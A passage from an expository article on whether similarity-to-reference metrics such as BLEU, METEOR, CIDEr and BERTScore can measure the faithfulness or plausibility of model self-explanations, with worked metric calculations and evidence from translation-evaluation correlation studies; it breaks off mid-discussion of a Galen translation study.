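# Can similarity to human-written references measure whether a model's explanations are faithful?

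## Self-explanations, faithfulness and plausibility

A self-explanation is a model's stated reason for its answer. For example, a language model that has labelled a film review "negative" can add that the reviewer found the plot tedious, and a model that answers questions about photographs can name the object that determined its answer. Some models write the explanation after the answer (answer-first) and some write it before (rationale-first), as Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) call these orders in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*. The order can change the answer considerably. On one class of image questions, a model they tested gave the same answer under both orders only 58% of the time.

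Researchers who build such models need a way to grade the explanations. A common automatic method computes how closely the model's explanation resembles a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same input. Examples include BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and CIDEr, which comes from image captioning. These scores take little effort to compute and anyone can rerun them, but it is much less clear what they measure when the text is an explanation.

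### Where the references come from

Grading by resemblance needs a large supply of human explanations, and three datasets from 2018 provided hundreds of thousands of them.

The first, e-SNLI, concerns pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, hired 6,325 crowd workers to explain the labels of about 570,000 pairs. Each worker saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and then wrote a sentence that reused at least half of them. One worker explained why the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed": "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

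VQA-X does the same for questions about photographs. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) chose questions that a person would need to be at least nine years old to answer, because easier ones, such as what color a banana is, leave little to explain. For a photograph of people with motorcycles, the question is "Can these people arrest someone?" The answer is yes, and the explanation is "Because they are Vancouver police", which a viewer can read on the motorcycles' banner. According to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), a short early account of the dataset, annotators were given the image, question and answer, and wrote the clause that would follow "because".

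The third dataset, VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning), holds 290,000 questions about stills from films. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) reports that workers saw a still with its people and objects tagged, along with captions from the surrounding clip, and wrote the question, the answer and the rationale themselves. One question is why a customer in a diner is pointing at another customer while looking at the server. To answer it, the viewer has to work out that the customer is telling the server who ordered the pancakes.

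The e-SNLI and VQA-X workers justified an answer that somebody else had fixed, while the VCR workers justified their own. All of them worked from the input and the correct answer, with no model involved. This is typical of explanation datasets. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 of them in *Teach Me to Explain* and described their contents as human justifications for the true label. They also pointed out that an annotator who doubts a label assigned by someone else will produce an explanation that is "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess".

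A reference is an argument for the correct answer. In e-SNLI, explanations are so closely tied to labels that Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone with 96.83% accuracy. If a model answers "neutral" where the correct label is "contradiction", the reference supports a conclusion the model did not reach, so it cannot describe how the model reached its own answer.

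The references also vary in quality. Camburu and colleagues discarded and recollected the 11% of explanations that followed a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", but still found an error rate of 9.62% in a hand-checked sample, rising to nearly 20% for entailment. In CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for commonsense questions, Wiegreffe and Marasović found the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" attached to 529 items, probably by a single annotator. Even when a reference is good, other explanations are usually just as valid. e-SNLI has three explanations for each test pair but only one for each training pair, and Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that with one reference, a reasonable explanation can score lower because it explains the answer differently.

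### Why researchers graded explanations like translations

When every test item comes with a human-written explanation, generating explanations resembles captioning, and early systems treated it that way. Park and colleagues' model encodes the image, the question and its own predicted answer, then generates a sentence one word at a time. It learned to do this by imitating the human sentences in the training set. The natural check on such training is to test how well the model imitates human sentences for new items, and captioning already had metrics for this. Park and colleagues used five of them (BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE), all of which measure how similar a generated sentence is to the "ground truth" one.

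The term "ground truth" is ambiguous here. The human-written sentence is a fair standard for how to justify the answer, but nobody had established that it described how the model reached that answer.

Doubts about these scores date back to the papers that introduced the datasets. Park and colleagues added human judges because automatic scores do not always match human preference, and they showed the judges only items that the model had answered correctly. Camburu and colleagues found that their model's explanations scored 22.40 BLEU against two human references, almost the same as a third human explanation (22.51). But when they read the explanations for the correctly labelled pairs among the first hundred test items, they judged only about 35% of them correct, and they concluded that BLEU was unreliable for the task. VCR avoids the problem by making rationales a multiple-choice test, on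 the grounds that existing metrics "often prefer incorrect machine-written text over correct human-written text".

Recent papers still score model explanations by their similarity to reference explanations. *AVID* (2026), a benchmark on mismatches between sound and picture, uses BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints a 2025 conference paper that used BERTScore and a version of BLEU to compare generated explanations with the human ones in e-SNLI. BERTScore compares vectors from a language model instead of exact words. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested whether models explain themselves worse after quantization, a compression that stores their parameters at lower precision. Part of their evaluation used BARTScore, in which a language model rates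 how well the generated text and the human reference predict each other, and they cited precedents from 2022 and 2025.

All of these are reference-based scores, a term that also covers setups in which a second language model acts as judge and can see the reference. Since 2018, researchers have changed what they say these scores measure. Wang and colleagues present BARTScore as a measure of plausibility rather than of explanation quality in general, and they test faithfulness separately.

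### Faithful, plausible, correct, fluent

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) did much to establish the current use of both terms. It defines plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg complained that in many papers, researchers conflated the two or never named the one they were testing. One of their examples, a component that learns from human explanations to write a text about the model's decision, matches the systems above almost exactly. They wrote that such training favours plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness.

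They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. A one- or two-sentence explanation of a very large computation must leave things out, and no written explanation would meet a standard of perfect faithfulness. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs.

An explanation can be faithful or plausible even when the model's answer is wrong. In one of the e-SNLI examples, the model overlooked the words "facing the camera" in the premise and chose "neutral" where the right label was "entailment". Its explanation made good sense if one also overlooked those words, and may well have been an accurate account of why the model made the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted correct labels kept out of faithfulness tests because people need to understand a model's mistakes at least as much as its successes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues,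 2026) cites two recent studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive although its answer was wrong.

Fluency is distinct from both faithfulness and plausibility. The human reference "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it", from e-SNLI, is clumsy English but gives a convincing reason. A fluent explanation can also be wrong. Camburu and colleagues report a generated explanation of 20 words that a single wrong word made incorrect, and such an error need not affect the grammar.

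The definition of plausibility has drifted since 2020. Herrewijnen and colleagues define it as either how convincing an explanation appears or how well it aligns with human reasoning, and Wang and colleagues describe it as resemblance to explanations that humans wrote. If plausibility means resemblance to human explanations, a similarity score measures it by definition. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which concerns how convincing an explanation is to people, a similarity score measures plausibility only if people are more convinced by explanations that resemble the reference, and that has to be tested.

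### Four cases

An invented example shows how the two properties combine. Two models are given the e-SNLI premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and an added hypothesis, "The man is sleeping." Both correctly label the pair a contradiction, but model A compares the two sentences, while model B uses only the word "sleeping." Model B is realistic, since Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network that saw only the hypothesis picked the right label 67% of the time, and "sleeping" was one of the words that appeared mostly in contradictions.

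| What led to "contradiction" | The explanation | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: comparing the sentences | "A man leaning over a truck is awake." | Yes | Yes |
| Model B: the word "sleeping" | "Hypotheses that contain 'sleeping' are usually contradictions." | Yes | No |
| Model B: the word "sleeping" | "A man leaning over a truck is awake." | No | Yes |
| Model B: the word "sleeping" | "People wear orange vests only outdoors." | No | No |

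Models A and B both write the same sentence about leaning over a truck. The sentence is equally convincing in both cases, but it is faithful only when model A writes it. A reader who sees only the text could not tell which model wrote it.

The explanation that reports the shortcut is the useful one for debugging, because the shortcut will fail on other inputs. A reader might well believe it as an account of the model, but it gives them no reason to think that the man is awake, so it is implausible only as an argument for the answer. "Convincing" can refer to either the account or the argument, and the datasets use it for the argument, since their annotators set out to show why an answer is right. *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar line between introspective explanations, which concern a model's internal logic, and ones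 that justify its predictions in terms people find easy to follow.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought that explanations that are plausible but unfaithful could be the worst kind. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning, whereas a nonsensical explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

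The table also depends on knowing what led to the answer, which no one knows for a real model. Faithfulness tests are meant to provide some of that knowledge.

### Separate measures for highlighted words

A highlight explanation is a simpler kind of explanation, a selection of words from the input that supposedly drove the prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the correct label, and proposed separate families of scores for plausibility and faithfulness.

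They measured plausibility by agreement with the human highlights. If a model selects a set of words, one can count the overlap with the human selection. If it scores every word by importance, one can check how highly it ranks the words humans marked.

For faithfulness they ignored the human highlights and ran the model again. Write p(x) for the probability that the model assigns to its own predicted answer on input x, and r for the highlighted words. Then

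- comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)
- sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the highlighted words drove the prediction, deleting them should make the model much less confident, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those words should leave its confidence about the same, so sufficiency should be near zero or negative. Neither formula uses the correct label or human annotations.

The two families of measures often rank methods differently. DeYoung and colleagues compared, among other methods, attention weights (numbers inside the network that set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text) with LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the human highlights, 0.417 to 0.280, while LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 to 0.129. Across the seven datasets,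 attention agreed better with people on five, and LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. A researcher who looked only at agreement with people would usually have picked the method whose highlights mattered less to the model. On e-SNLI, however, LIME scored higher on both measures, so the words people mark and the words a model depends on can coincide.

DeYoung and colleagues called their faithfulness scores a starting point and considered the best way to measure faithfulness an open question. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations across languages, still reports agreement with human highlights separately from comprehensiveness, one of those faithfulness scores.

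Deletion tests of faithfulness are harder to apply to free-text explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example in which the premise describes a dog racing on a track, the hypothesis puts the dog in its yard, and the explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." This explanation uses a fact that appears nowhere in the input, so deleting input words cannot test all of it. Comparing it with a human-written explanation takes only one line of code. Faithfulness tests for free text do exist, but they took more work to develop, and similarity scores were already available.

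Do those scores measure plausibility, meaning that people find an explanation more convincing when it scores higher against a reference? And do they measure faithfulness, even though the person who wrote the reference never saw the model?

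## How the scores are computed

Reference-based scores differ mainly in what they count as a match between an explanation and its reference. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021), a benchmark for models that explain their answers about images, includes a test item short enough to score by hand. The item pairs a photograph with the hypothesis "The people are flying kites at the beach." The correct label is "contradiction", and the reference explanation is "construction site is different from the beach".

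The reference reads oddly because its writer had read a caption, presumably one that mentioned a construction site, and had not seen the photograph. The item belongs to e-SNLI-VE, a dataset that takes its explanations from e-SNLI. The premises in e-SNLI were originally photo captions, and e-SNLI-VE replaces each caption with its photograph.

Four models explained the label:

- e-UG, which Kayser and colleagues built: "People cannot be flying kites while they are standing on a street."
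- PJ-X, which Park and colleagues introduced along with VQA-X: "People cannot be flying and flying at the same time."
- FME, another earlier model: "People cannot be walking and flying kites at the same time."
- RVT, also an earlier model: "People can't be riding kites while they are flying kites."

According to Kayser and colleagues, only e-UG's explanation describes the photograph accurately and justifies the answer. A fifth explanation, "construction site is the same as the beach", was invented for this report to reverse the meaning of the reference.

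### BLEU

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It measures precision, the share of n-grams in the text under test (the "candidate") that also occur in a reference. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, give the formula that their public server applies to image captions. With equal weight on each n-gram length, it comes to:

- pₙ = clipped n-gram matches ÷ number of n-grams in the candidate
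- b = 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate in words
- BLEU-N = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

N is the length of the longest n-grams counted, usually 4.

Clipping limits the credit for an n-gram to the number of times it occurs in a single reference. Without it, the candidate "the the the" would have perfect precision against any reference that contains "the".

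Matches between single words measure shared vocabulary, and matches between longer n-grams also measure word order. BLEU combines the precisions for each n-gram length using a geometric mean (the Nth root of the product of N precisions), which is zero if any precision is zero.

The factor b is the brevity penalty. Precision doesn't measure what a candidate leaves out, so the candidate "the beach" would have perfect precision against the kite reference. Because the candidate has 2 words and the reference has 7, b = e^(1 − 7/2) ≈ 0.08, which lowers the candidate's BLEU-2 from 1 to 0.08.

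All five kite explanations are longer than the reference, so b = 1 for each. The accurate explanation has 12 words, none of which occur in the reference, and its BLEU-1 is 0. PJ-X's nonsensical explanation has 10 words and shares "the", so its BLEU-1 is 1/10. (These counts treat "cannot" as one word. The Penn Treebank rules that the COCO server follows split it in two, which would make the score 1/11.)

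The invented reversal scores far higher. Five of its 8 words match ("construction", "site", "is", "beach" and, after clipping, one of its two uses of "the"), so p₁ = 5/8. Three of its 7 word pairs match ("construction site", "site is" and "the beach"), so p₂ = 3/7. BLEU-2 is therefore √(5/8 × 3/7) ≈ 0.52.

BLEU also penalizes swapping cause and effect only slightly when the n-grams are short, as Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) point out in *BERTScore*, though the swap matters a great deal in an explanation. For example, if the reference is "the street is wet because it rained" and the candidate is "it rained because the street is wet", every word matches, as do 4 of the 6 word pairs. BLEU-2 is therefore √(1 × 4/6) ≈ 0.82, even though the candidate has the causation backwards.

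Single sentences rarely share longer n-grams with a reference. The reversed kite explanation shares one three-word sequence with the reference and no four-word sequence, so its BLEU-4 is 0, the same as for the other four explanations. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, warned that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless for this reason. BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where the program adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing. Some later versions smooth the counts so that a single sentence can score above zero.

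### ROUGE-L and METEOR

ROUGE comes from research on summarization, where the main worry is that a summary leaves something out. Its scores therefore emphasize recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, defined several variants, and Kayser and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest common subsequence. This is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If it has L words, then:

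- recall R = L ÷ words in the reference
- precision P = L ÷ words in the candidate
- ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP ÷ (R + β²P)

The constant β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. The COCO server uses 1.2, which favours recall slightly.

Lin's example has the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one pair of adjacent words with the reference, so a score based on such pairs is the same for both. The longest common subsequence has three words for the first candidate and two for the second, so ROUGE-L with β = 1 gives them 0.75 and 0.5. But ROUGE-L counts only one subsequence, so for the candidate "the gunman police killed" it counts either "the gunman" or "police killed", although the reference contains both.

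For the reversed kite explanation, the longest common subsequence is "construction site is the beach". Recall is 5/7, precision is 5/8 and ROUGE-L is about 0.67. The subsequence skips "the same as", the words that reverse the meaning.

Banerjee and Lavie designed METEOR to fix several weaknesses they saw in BLEU, including its lack of recall. METEOR pairs up individual words between the candidate and the reference, each word with at most one partner. It looks first for identical words, then for words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), and then for synonyms listed in WordNet, a large lexical database. With P and R as the shares of candidate and reference words that found a partner, the original formula is:

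- F = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)
- penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matched words)³
- METEOR = F × (1 − penalty)

F is a weighted average that puts most of the weight on recall. The penalty for differences in word order is based on chunks, which are stretches of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Scattered matches produce many chunks, and if no two matched words are adjacent, the penalty reaches its maximum and halves the score. Later versions also match paraphrases and use adjustable constants, so published METEOR scores often differ from what the 2005 formula would give.

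In the reversed kite explanation, the five matched words form two chunks, "construction site is" and "the beach". F is about 0.70, the penalty is only 0.032, and the score is about 0.68. The results for all five explanations are:

| Explanation | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR (identical words only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG (accurate) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RVT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PJ-X | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
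| FME | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Invented reversal | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The accurate explanation ties for the lowest score, and the one that means the opposite of the reference scores highest by a wide margin. This is a single item with an unhelpful reference, and the top-scoring explanation is invented, so the table doesn't show how often such rankings occur. Kayser and colleagues investigated that by correlating the scores with human ratings.

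More references would help. Suppose a second annotator had written "the people are standing on a street". BLEU counts matches with any reference, so 6 of the 12 words in e-UG's explanation would match, and its BLEU-1 would rise from 0 to 0.5. PJ-X's would rise only to 0.2.

The number of references has a large effect on real data too. Chen and colleagues collected an extra human caption for each test image and scored it as if a model had written it. These captions got a BLEU-4 of 0.217 with 5 references per image, and 0.471 on a subset of images with 40 references. Explanation datasets such as e-SNLI have 5 or fewer references per example.

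### CIDEr and SPICE

PJ-X's explanation beat the accurate one because it happened to contain "the". CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed for image captions, largely removes this kind of accident by giving common n-grams less weight. It first reduces each word to its stem, then gives every n-gram in a sentence a weight known as TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

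- weight = (count of the n-gram in the sentence ÷ count of all n-grams in the sentence) × log(number of images ÷ number of images whose references contain the n-gram)

The first factor is larger for n-grams that make up more of the sentence, and the second is larger for n-grams that are rare in the dataset. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 900 have "the" in their references and only 5 have "construction". The logarithms are about 0.11 and 5.3, so a match on "construction" has about fifty times the weight.

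The weights for all n-grams of a given length form a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per n-gram. CIDEr compares the candidate's vector with each reference's vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they have no n-gram in common. For a candidate c and references s₁ to sₘ, with g(c) and g(sⱼ) as their vectors for n-grams of length n:

- CIDErₙ = (1/m) × Σⱼ [g(c) · g(sⱼ)] ÷ [‖g(c)‖ ‖g(sⱼ)‖]
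- CIDEr = average of CIDEr₁, CIDEr₂, CIDEr₃ and CIDEr₄

On the kite item, PJ-X's match on "the" would now add almost nothing to its score. The accurate explanation would still get 0 because it shares no n-gram with the reference. The reversal would still score well because it contains "construction", "site" and "beach". CIDEr also depends on the rest of the dataset, so the same explanation and reference can get a different score in another test set.

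Many published results use CIDEr-D, a variant that Vedantam and colleagues made harder to game. It skips the stemming, clips repeated n-grams and penalizes differences in length. A 12-word candidate compared with a 7-word reference keeps e^(−25/72), or about 71%, of its score. CIDEr-D also multiplies the result by 10, so its maximum is 10 rather than 1. Chen and colleagues scored human captions against 5 references and got 0.854.

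Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr to measure how closely a caption matches the way most people describe an image, not how much people like the caption. They noted that "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like". They considered five references too few to establish how a majority would describe an image, and collected 50 for each image in their own datasets. One reference can't establish how a majority would explain something, so on an explanation dataset with one reference per item, CIDEr measures similarity to one person's sentence.

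SPICE (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) parses the candidate and the references into objects, attributes and relations. For example, "a young girl standing on top of a tennis court" yields items such as "girl", "girl is young" and "girl on top of court". The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over these items, and WordNet synonyms count as matches.

### BERTScore and BLEURT

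All of these scores need shared words, or at least synonyms that somebody has listed. Zhang and colleagues give the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU and METEOR both prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". Their BERTScore compares meanings more flexibly. It runs both texts through BERT or a similar language model, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. For reference tokens xᵢ and candidate tokens yⱼ, with every vector scaled to length 1:

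- recall R = average over i of maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)
- precision P = average over j of maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)
- BERTScore F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Recall is the average similarity between each reference token and the candidate token most similar to it. Precision is the average similarity between each candidate token and the reference token most similar to it. The matching is "greedy", meaning that more than one token can be matched to the same token. An optional setting gives rare tokens more weight, much as CIDEr does.

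BERTScore should give the accurate kite explanation some credit, since "street" is presumably closer to "site" than an unrelated word is. It is less useful for detecting the reversal. Suppose the five reference words that reappear in the reversal each have a best match with similarity 0.95, and "different" and "from" each have a best match with similarity 0.6. Recall is then (5 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.6) ÷ 7 = 0.85. These similarities are made up, but BERTScore does average this way, so the word that determines the sentence's meaning supplies only one of the seven values in the average.

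Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range, because even unrelated sentences have fairly similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring a million random pairs of sentences to get a baseline b, then reporting (score − b) ÷ (1 − b). If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.87 would become 0.35. The rescaling makes scores easier to read and leaves the ranking of systems unchanged.

BLEURT replaces the fixed formula with a trained one. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, trained BERT to take a reference and a candidate together and predict the rating a human judge had given the candidate. Human ratings are scarce, with only 5,360 in one of their training sets, so they added a preliminary training stage. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and altered them by having BERT fill in masked words, by translating them into another language and back, and by deleting words at random.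 This produced about 6.5 million pairs of original and altered text. For each pair, the model learned to predict several quantities that a computer can calculate, including BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and the probability that one text entails or contradicts the other. They then trained it on the human ratings.

Unlike n-gram counts, BLEURT is at least somewhat prepared for a candidate like the reversal, because its training included the entailment task. However, the ratings it was trained on came mostly from people judging translated news. Unless researchers retrain it, BLEURT predicts how well such a judge would say an explanation conveys the meaning of the reference.

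The scores also have very different scales. In Kayser and colleagues' results, e-UG's explanations on VQA-X scored 23.2 on BLEU-4, 74.1 on CIDEr and 87.0 on BERTScore, all multiplied by 100. On VCR, where the references are more complex and speculative, they scored 4.3, 32.7 and 79.0. BLEU-4 fell by about four fifths and BERTScore by less than a tenth. A BERTScore of 79 is therefore hard to interpret without scores from other systems on the same dataset.

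Kayser and colleagues combined BERTScore, ROUGE-L, SPICE, CIDEr and METEOR into a single number, using harmonic means so that the weakest scores would count most. They used this number to choose training settings, because paying people to rate explanations from every setting would have cost too much. Similarity to the references therefore helped decide which model versions people rated.

### What goes into each score

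Anderson and colleagues state that SPICE ignores the image and treats caption evaluation as a purely linguistic task, as in machine translation. The other scores above do the same. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) lists the inputs of these and many newer captioning scores. One newer score, CLAIR, uses a language model to rate how well a caption agrees with the references, also without the image. Others, such as RefCLIP-S and Polos, use both the image and the references.

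| Score | Needed besides the candidate and its references | Uses the image or question? | Uses the model that wrote the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE-L | Nothing | No | No |
| METEOR | Stemmer, synonym list | No | No |
| CIDEr | References for the whole dataset | No | No |
| SPICE | Parser, synonym list | No | No |
| BERTScore | Language model | No | No |
| BLEURT | Language model trained on human ratings | No | No |
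| CLAIR | Language model as judge | No | No |
| RefCLIP-S, Polos | Model trained on images and text | Image | No |

A score computed without the image can't reflect the fact that the people in the kite photograph are standing on a street. It is based only on a reference that mentions a construction site. A score that uses the image could reward e-UG for mentioning the street, but a captioning score doesn't take the question or hypothesis as input.

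The table also omits the model's answer, which researchers usually use as a filter. Kayser and colleagues average the explanation scores only over items that the model answered correctly, then multiply by the model's accuracy to get an overall score. On VQA-X, e-UG was 80.5% accurate and averaged 45.4 on the combined automatic score, so its overall score was 36.5. This method in effect gives every explanation of a wrong answer a zero, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The e-SNLI model that overlooked "facing the camera" would therefore get a zero for its explanation, even if the explanation accurately described the mistake.

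The last column is "No" in every row, so each metric would give the same score to models A and B, which wrote the same sentence about the pickup truck for different reasons.

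## Agreement with human judgment in translation, captioning and other text generation

Researchers usually test a reference-based score by having people rate the same texts and checking whether the score correlates with their ratings. Translation researchers have tested BLEU this way for about twenty years, so the largest body of evidence on these scores concerns translation.

Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, compared BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medical research. A trial of an AIDS drug may measure the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of waiting to see whether they live longer. This is acceptable only if other studies have shown that a lower viral load predicts a longer or healthier life. Similarly, BLEU measures overlap with a reference instead of whether a system's output is useful to its readers, so studies need to show that higher BLEU scores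 predict more useful output.

### Correlation coefficients

Most validation studies report one of three coefficients. For a set of outputs with scores xᵢ and human ratings yᵢ, whose averages are x̄ and ȳ:

- Pearson's r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]
- Spearman's ρ = Pearson's r, computed on ranks instead of the values themselves
- Kendall's τ = (pairs in the same order by score and by rating − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

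All three run from −1 to 1, but they can differ a lot on the same data. Here are five invented translation systems, with BLEU multiplied by 100:

| System | Human rating | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 33 |
| B | 81 | 32 |
| C | 82 | 31 |
| D | 83 | 30 |
| E | 40 | 10 |

Pearson's r is 0.98, Spearman's ρ is 0 and Kendall's τ is −0.2. BLEU and the raters both put the terrible system E last, but BLEU ranks the other four in the reverse of the raters' order. Pearson's r depends on distances, and E is so far from the rest that it contributes most of each sum in the formula. Reporting only r = 0.98 would hide the fact that BLEU is useless for choosing among the four systems anyone would consider using.

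The strength of a correlation also depends on what each data point is. In a text-level correlation, each point is one text, with its own score and rating. In a system-level correlation, each point is one system, with a combined score and an average rating for a whole test set. System-level correlations are usually higher because chance errors in the scores average out. A good translation that happens to use different words from the reference gets an undeservedly low score, but over thousands of sentences this happens to most systems about equally often. Averaging doesn't help if one system consistently words things differently from the people who wrote the references.

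Explanation researchers rely on system-level agreement when they compare two models by average CIDEr, and on text-level agreement when they use a score to decide whether a particular explanation is good.

### BLEU's record

Reiter searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers in June 2017 for studies that correlated standard BLEU with human evaluations of at least five systems or texts. The search produced 284 correlations from 34 papers.

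To judge whether a correlation is high enough, Reiter borrowed thresholds from a German institute that assesses medical treatments. A correlation of 0.85 or more counts as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and 0 to 0.70 as low. The institute essentially disregards surrogate endpoints whose correlation with the clinical outcome is low.

BLEU met this standard only at the system level for machine translation, where most correlations were medium or high. Text-level correlations for translation were poor, as were correlations at both levels for natural language generation, where a system produces text from something other than a text in another language. Five of the six correlations for other kinds of systems were low. Reiter later read several papers that the search had missed and found them consistent with these results.

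Even in this favourable setting, BLEU's agreement with human judgment varied widely from year to year. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest and collects human judgments of the competing systems. For English-to-German news translation, BLEU's system-level correlation with those judgments was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013, 0.22 in 2014 and 0.78 in 2016. WMT switched from Spearman's to Pearson's coefficient in 2014, which may explain some of the variation, but the rise from −0.43 to 0.83 came before the switch. The language pair and type of text stayed the same, and BLEU's formula had barely changed since 2002.

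The set of competing systems did change. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest that the low correlations before 2013 may come from strong rule-based systems, which tended to get low BLEU scores. Systems trained on human translations presumably matched the references' wording more closely. If so, BLEU was partly measuring how a system had been built. For explanations, the analogous comparison would be between a model trained to imitate the reference explanations and one that was not.

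Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU for diagnostic evaluation of translation systems, as a quick check during development to separate bad ideas from good ones. The evidence does not support using it for other kinds of generated text or for single texts, and BLEU should not be a paper's main evidence that one method is better than another. Grading self-explanations by BLEU is therefore unsupported because they are not translations, and grading them one at a time is also unsupported because it scores single texts.

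Scores designed for captioning agree with human judgments of captions better than BLEU does, though not well by Reiter's thresholds. *CLIPScore* (Hessel et al., 2021) used about 17,000 expert judgments, on a scale from 1 to 4, of how accurately a caption describes a photograph. At text level, Kendall's coefficient was 0.308 for BLEU-4 and 0.439 for CIDEr, which both compare the caption only with reference captions. It was higher for CLIPScore (0.512), which compares the caption directly with the photograph and needs no reference, and highest for RefCLIP-S (0.530), which uses both the photograph and references. Kendall's coefficient tends to be smaller than Pearson's on the same data, so Reiter's thresholds apply only loosely.

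Code review comments resemble explanations more than captions do, because a reviewer has to give reasons. A 2025 study of such comments found a Spearman correlation of only 0.22 between BLEU and human ratings.

### Bad systems and good translations

The problem with system E also arises in real data. Mathur and colleagues reanalysed WMT's 2019 results after removing outliers, which they identified from the human ratings alone. They divided each system's distance from the median rating by 1.483 times the median of those distances, and treated any system with a result above 2.5 as an outlier. In the invented example, E gets about 28 and D, the next highest, gets 1.3.

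| Language pair and score | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, BLEU | 0.97 (22 systems) | 0.81 (20 systems) |
| English–Kazakh, BLEU | 0.85 (11 systems) | 0.58 (9 systems) |
| English–German, YiSi-2 | 0.92 (22 systems) | −0.01 (20 systems) |

On English–Kazakh, removing two outlier systems lowered BLEU's correlation with human judgment from "high" to "low" on Reiter's scale. YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference, and its correlation of 0.92 came entirely from the outliers. Outliers can also hide real agreement. On Gujarati–English, removing one raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97, because most metrics had scored that system too highly.

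Small samples are also a problem. BLEU's correlation with the human ratings was 1 among the German–English systems that people ranked second to fifth, but −1 among the top four. Replacing one system reversed the result, so a correlation from four systems of similar quality is close to meaningless.

Mathur and colleagues therefore also examined how researchers decide whether one system is better than another. They compared differences in BLEU with human judgments across 1,362 pairs of systems. Where the difference in BLEU was not statistically significant, people still judged one system to be better in about half of the pairs. Where it was significant but less than 3 points, people saw no significant difference in more than half. Even for gaps of 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Most published improvements were of 1 or 2 points, and improvements of that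 size were real only about half the time.

Correlations with human judgment also tend to disappear when every output is good. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini translate 20 passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Ten came from *On Mixtures*, a work of natural philosophy, and ten from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. Specialists marked the errors in all 60 translations without knowing which model had written each one. They scored each translation by subtracting points from 100 for each error, 25 times as many for a critical error as for a minor one, and adjusting for the passage's length.

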